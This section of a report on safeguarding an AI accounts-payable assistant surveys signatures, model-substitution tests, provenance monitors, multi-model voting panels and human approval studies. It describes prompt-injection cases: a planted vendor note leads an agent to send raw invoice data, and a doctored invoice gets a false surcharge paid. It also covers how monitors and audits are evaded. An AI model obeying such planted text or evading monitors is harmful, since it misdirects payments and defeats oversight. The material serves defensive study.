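A digital signature can reveal changes made after the model wrote its answer, such as changes by a relay. The provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a hash of the answer, a short string that changes if any character of the answer changes, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The company's software hashes the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. A relay that changes one digit of the account number cannot produce a matching signature without the secret key.

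If the signature covers only the answer, a relay can still deliver a genuine answer from last month, or alter the company's request and pass on the model's genuine answer to the altered version. The provider must therefore sign the answer together with a hash of the request. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) takes similar precautions in a system where several AI models vote on changes to a company's cloud computing. Each signed vote includes hashes of the proposed change and the evidence for it, plus an increasing counter, so nobody can reuse an old vote for a new proposal. The software that checks the votes takes public keys only from its own register, because an attacker could otherwise supply a forged signature along with a matching key.

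A signature shows who held the key but not what software the signer was running. Hardware attestation can identify the software. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's operator cannot easily read or change. The processor hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The company can compare this hash with that of a published program that passes answers on unchanged. If the hashes match, the company could in principle use a relay without trusting the people who run it.

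Neither method shows that an answer is true. If a doctored invoice has misled the model, the provider will sign the thief's account number like any other output. Similarly, He and Yu note that valid signatures in their own system prove that the required votes took place, but not that the approved change is safe. The packaging company also cannot introduce signatures on its own, because the provider has to create them.

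### Which model is answering

A provider or relay can charge for one model and run a cheaper one, probably to save money. The substitute may also be easier to fool. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes a statistical way to detect a substituted model. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. One way to measure the similarity of two answers is to count the positions where they have the same token. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be as similar, on average, as answers from the same set.

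*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this test can be very weak. In one experiment, the substitute was the same small model with its weights stored less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The probability of detecting the substitution stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Differences in the software that runs a model can also make two copies of the same model look different.

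*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a newer method that requests one-token answers and compares how often each token appears with the frequencies from a trusted copy of the model. An audit needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. According to the paper, a dishonest provider might recognise published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or imitate the genuine model's answer frequencies. One of the malicious relays described earlier was also hard to test because it behaved honestly for its first 50 requests.

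These tests examine a service in general, whereas *DiFR* (2025) can check a particular answer by replaying the request on a trusted copy of the model. With random token selection switched off, two copies should produce the same text, apart from small differences in how each machine does the arithmetic. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three alternatives. If a relay had swapped the account number, the replay would probably show that the trusted copy would never have produced the thief's digits.

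The method already works for open models and requires nothing from the provider. *DiFR* suggests replaying a random sample of answers, which will reveal systematic problems. But if a relay alters only one payment a year, a company that replays 1% of its answers has only a 1% chance of checking the altered one. The company would do better to replay every answer that leads to a large payment.

Customers have no copy of a closed model to rerun, so the provider has to supply the evidence. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model without revealing the weights. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, so an auditor can confirm that the committed model produced the answer from the given prompt. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

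In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records intermediate results as the model writes its answer, and the client recomputes only selected parts inside a trusted execution environment. As *NanoZK* points out, a provider that knows in advance which parts an auditor will check can tamper with the others, so the choice has to be unpredictable. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines success more narrowly, as a high chance of detecting substitute models from a specified class.

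None of these methods would detect a doctored invoice, because a trusted copy that reads the same invoice will probably write the same wrong number. A backdoored model would also pass if the backdoor was already in the weights when the provider published the hash.

### Records and sources

Ordinary code can compare the account number in the payment instruction with the one listed for that supplier in the supplier file, and block the payment if they differ. This works whether the wrong number came from the invoice, a poisoned model or a relay. The code has to run after the last point where someone could change the payment, and check the instruction that goes to the bank rather than the text on the approver's screen.

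Suppose instead that the contract allows a €900 surcharge for emergency deliveries, and the invoice falsely describes an ordinary delivery as an emergency. The assistant adds the surcharge and explains it in the note. The supplier and account are correct and the contract permits the amount, so the payment passes the check against the supplier file even though the reason for the surcharge is false. A second rule could compare the claim with the warehouse's delivery log if the log records which deliveries were emergencies, but companies keep much better records of names, dates and amounts than of reasons.

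Source tracing can help when there is no such record. The software tracks which document each claim came from and shows this to the approver. The screen would show beside the surcharge that the only source for the emergency is the supplier's own invoice. The approver would then know which claim to check and that the assistant has not confirmed it, but not whether the claim is false.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested tracing over several steps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history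 shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

Their monitor records every tool call and treats each new file as derived from everything that went into it. It detected 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60.0% when the researchers removed the links between files and their sources. The researchers also used it to block actions by agents running on two small open models. In 120 attacked runs per model, the number with unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 clean tasks.

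The detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell to 75.0% against attacks adapted to the monitor, and to 63.8% when the monitor could not see every event. When the monitor could not see every event and every uncertain case was blocked, the agent completed only 76.7% of its clean tasks. A company whose assistant uses a dozen systems, some with poor logs, should probably expect results closer to these.

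### A second model or a panel of models

A company can also ask another model to review the assistant's work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written briefs against companies' financial statements, which it could look up one line at a time. For each limit on lookups, the experiment included 25 briefs with planted errors. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. The reviewer therefore needed access to the records to catch the errors, and simple code can compare figures with records too.

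The experiment also shows why a reviewer might reasonably skip checks. Under the model's instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours, so making nine lookups per brief was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. If one invoice in 10,000 were doctored, a 27-minute check of every invoice would be worthwhile only if each missed one lost more than 4,500 hours. An automatic lookup takes a fraction of a second, so this reason for skipping checks hardly applies to it.

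Models may be more useful for finding errors that no simple rule covers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several leading models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An attacker could similarly get an assistant to leave a clause out of a contract summary, although a reviewer with the full contract would have a better chance of noticing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many correct passages.

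The benefit of using several models depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose doctored invoices fool each of three models 10% of the time, and the company pays if at least two approve. If the errors are independent, the chance that a doctored invoice fools at least two models is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the same invoices fool all three, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one model. If 5% of doctored invoices fool all three and the remaining errors are independent, the chance is about 5.8%.

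The company could instead require all three to approve, which would lower the failure rate to 0.1% if the errors were independent. But if each model rejected 5% of honest invoices, again independently, the company would reject about 14% of them.

He and Yu tested their voting system on 500 synthetic scenarios in which an agent proposes a change to a cloud system, such as deleting old backups. Two, four or seven models review the change, depending on the risk. Each has a specialist role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and receives the proposal, the evidence for it and a read-only copy of the relevant settings. The system gives more weight to votes from reviewers with a better record and lets some specialists veto a change.

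When the agent reviewed its own proposals, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones. Panels of copies of one model approved 21.0%, and the mixed panels approved 0.3%, or about two in 600 trials. The mixed panels also wrongly rejected fewer safe changes than the agent did when reviewing its own work (3.1% against 8.7%). They added a median delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk.

The comparison between the two kinds of panel is unfair, because the copies all ran a small, fast model, while the mixed panels could include two leading models. Replacing the specialist roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%, so the variety of models accounted for only part of the benefit. In a simulation, the mixed panels approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when their members' errors were unrelated and 8.4% when the errors coincided completely.

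He and Yu did not test financial transactions. The unsafe proposals in their tests were mostly blunders that reviewers could recognise from the system's settings, such as deleting the only usable backup. With the false emergency surcharge, every model would read the same claim on the same invoice, so the models would probably make the same mistakes. Giving one model the delivery log would probably help more than adding a fourth model to the panel.

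### Human reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking an invoice. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and planted errors in some of them. Each screen showed the figure and the original table. Participants caught 82% of errors such as wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. The chance of a bonus made no clear difference, but people more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

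These conditions favoured the participants, because checking was their only task, the source was in front of them, and four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. An approver who reads only that the bank details look fine does not see the account number or the record to compare it with. The false surcharge is also more like the errors that participants usually missed, because detecting it requires knowing what counts as an emergency.

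People notice far less when they are using an agent to get something else done. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with secretly compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Of those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed something odd or were unsure. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted suspicious answers. Only 2.7% of all participants identified the attack. The paper gives two sets of group sizes. Using the smaller set, the difference between the reminder and the alert is only three people in groups of 60, so the alert may be no better than the reminder.

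Professional expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a study of AI-drafted replies to patients, summarised by epocrates, primary care doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

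People look more closely when something visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that 36 people supervising a coding agent readily identified faults that made a check fail but often missed faults that passed the checks, even when they felt confident. A redirected payment is more like a fault that passes the checks, because the bank processes it normally.

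A better approval screen might help. Hossain and colleagues tested four screens with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
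| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from rearranging them was ten fewer unsafe approvals out of 120, which could be chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested another new display and found that people spent less time finding errors and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Even with the best screen in the table, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may also start to pay less attention when unsafe requests are rare, as they presumably are in an accounts department.

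### A control the agent cannot influence

Markovic reports that, for outcomes that must be right every time, PwC recommends adding a control that the agent cannot influence, such as a review, an approval procedure or a check by a separate system. These examples do not always meet that requirement. An approver who relies on the assistant's note is under the assistant's influence, and so is a second model that takes its facts from the note. A second model that reads the invoice itself is free of that influence, but the same planted text could fool it.

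The lookup in the supplier file passes PwC's test if the assistant cannot edit the file. A phone call to the supplier also passes if the phone number comes from the file, not the invoice. The approver's check could pass too, if the screen shows the account number from the payment instruction beside the one in the file and leaves out the assistant's opinion. The approval should apply only to that exact payment. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, the software checks again if any detail changes after the review.

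### Logs and reversal

Logs cannot stop a wrong payment, but they can help a company find its cause and prevent another. For the invoice, the company would need to keep the documents as the assistant read them, the model's original output, the payment instruction and what the approver saw. If the answers come through a relay, the company needs a copy of the original output that comes directly from the provider or carries the provider's signature.

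The log should not depend on what the assistant reports about itself. Hossain and colleagues built a recorder that captures the tool calls an agent makes and their effects, rather than the agent's description of them. He and Yu also use signed entries in a cryptographic chain, where each entry usually includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would break its link to the next.

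Suppose the real supplier complains six weeks after the €18,400 went to a thief. The company can search the logs for the thief's account number to find any other payments to that account, and any copies of the number in the supplier file, the document store or the assistant's memory that could mislead the assistant again.

Whether the company can undo the damage depends on the action. He and Yu score each proposed change for irreversibility, up to 1 for deleting a database. The overall risk depends on the highest of several scores, not their average, so an action that is hard to undo can get a stricter review even if it affects little else.

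A company can also make some actions easier to undo by delaying them. It could hold the first payment to any new account for three working days and notify the supplier through the contact details already on file. If the account belongs to a thief, the supplier can object before the money leaves. If the supplier really has changed banks, only its first payment to the new account is delayed.

Other mistakes need different repairs. A company can restore a database entry if it has kept the earlier version, but it cannot recall an email that a customer has read. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies what an agent should do after causing harm, such as sending spam. In the study, 30 people rated how different agents responded. Giving the repair to the assistant that made the mistake is risky, because the text that misled it may still be in its documents or memory. Companies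 also need to plan repairs in advance, but only 39% of the leaders PwC asked had fully formal plans for keeping critical operations running, or restoring them, after a cyber incident.
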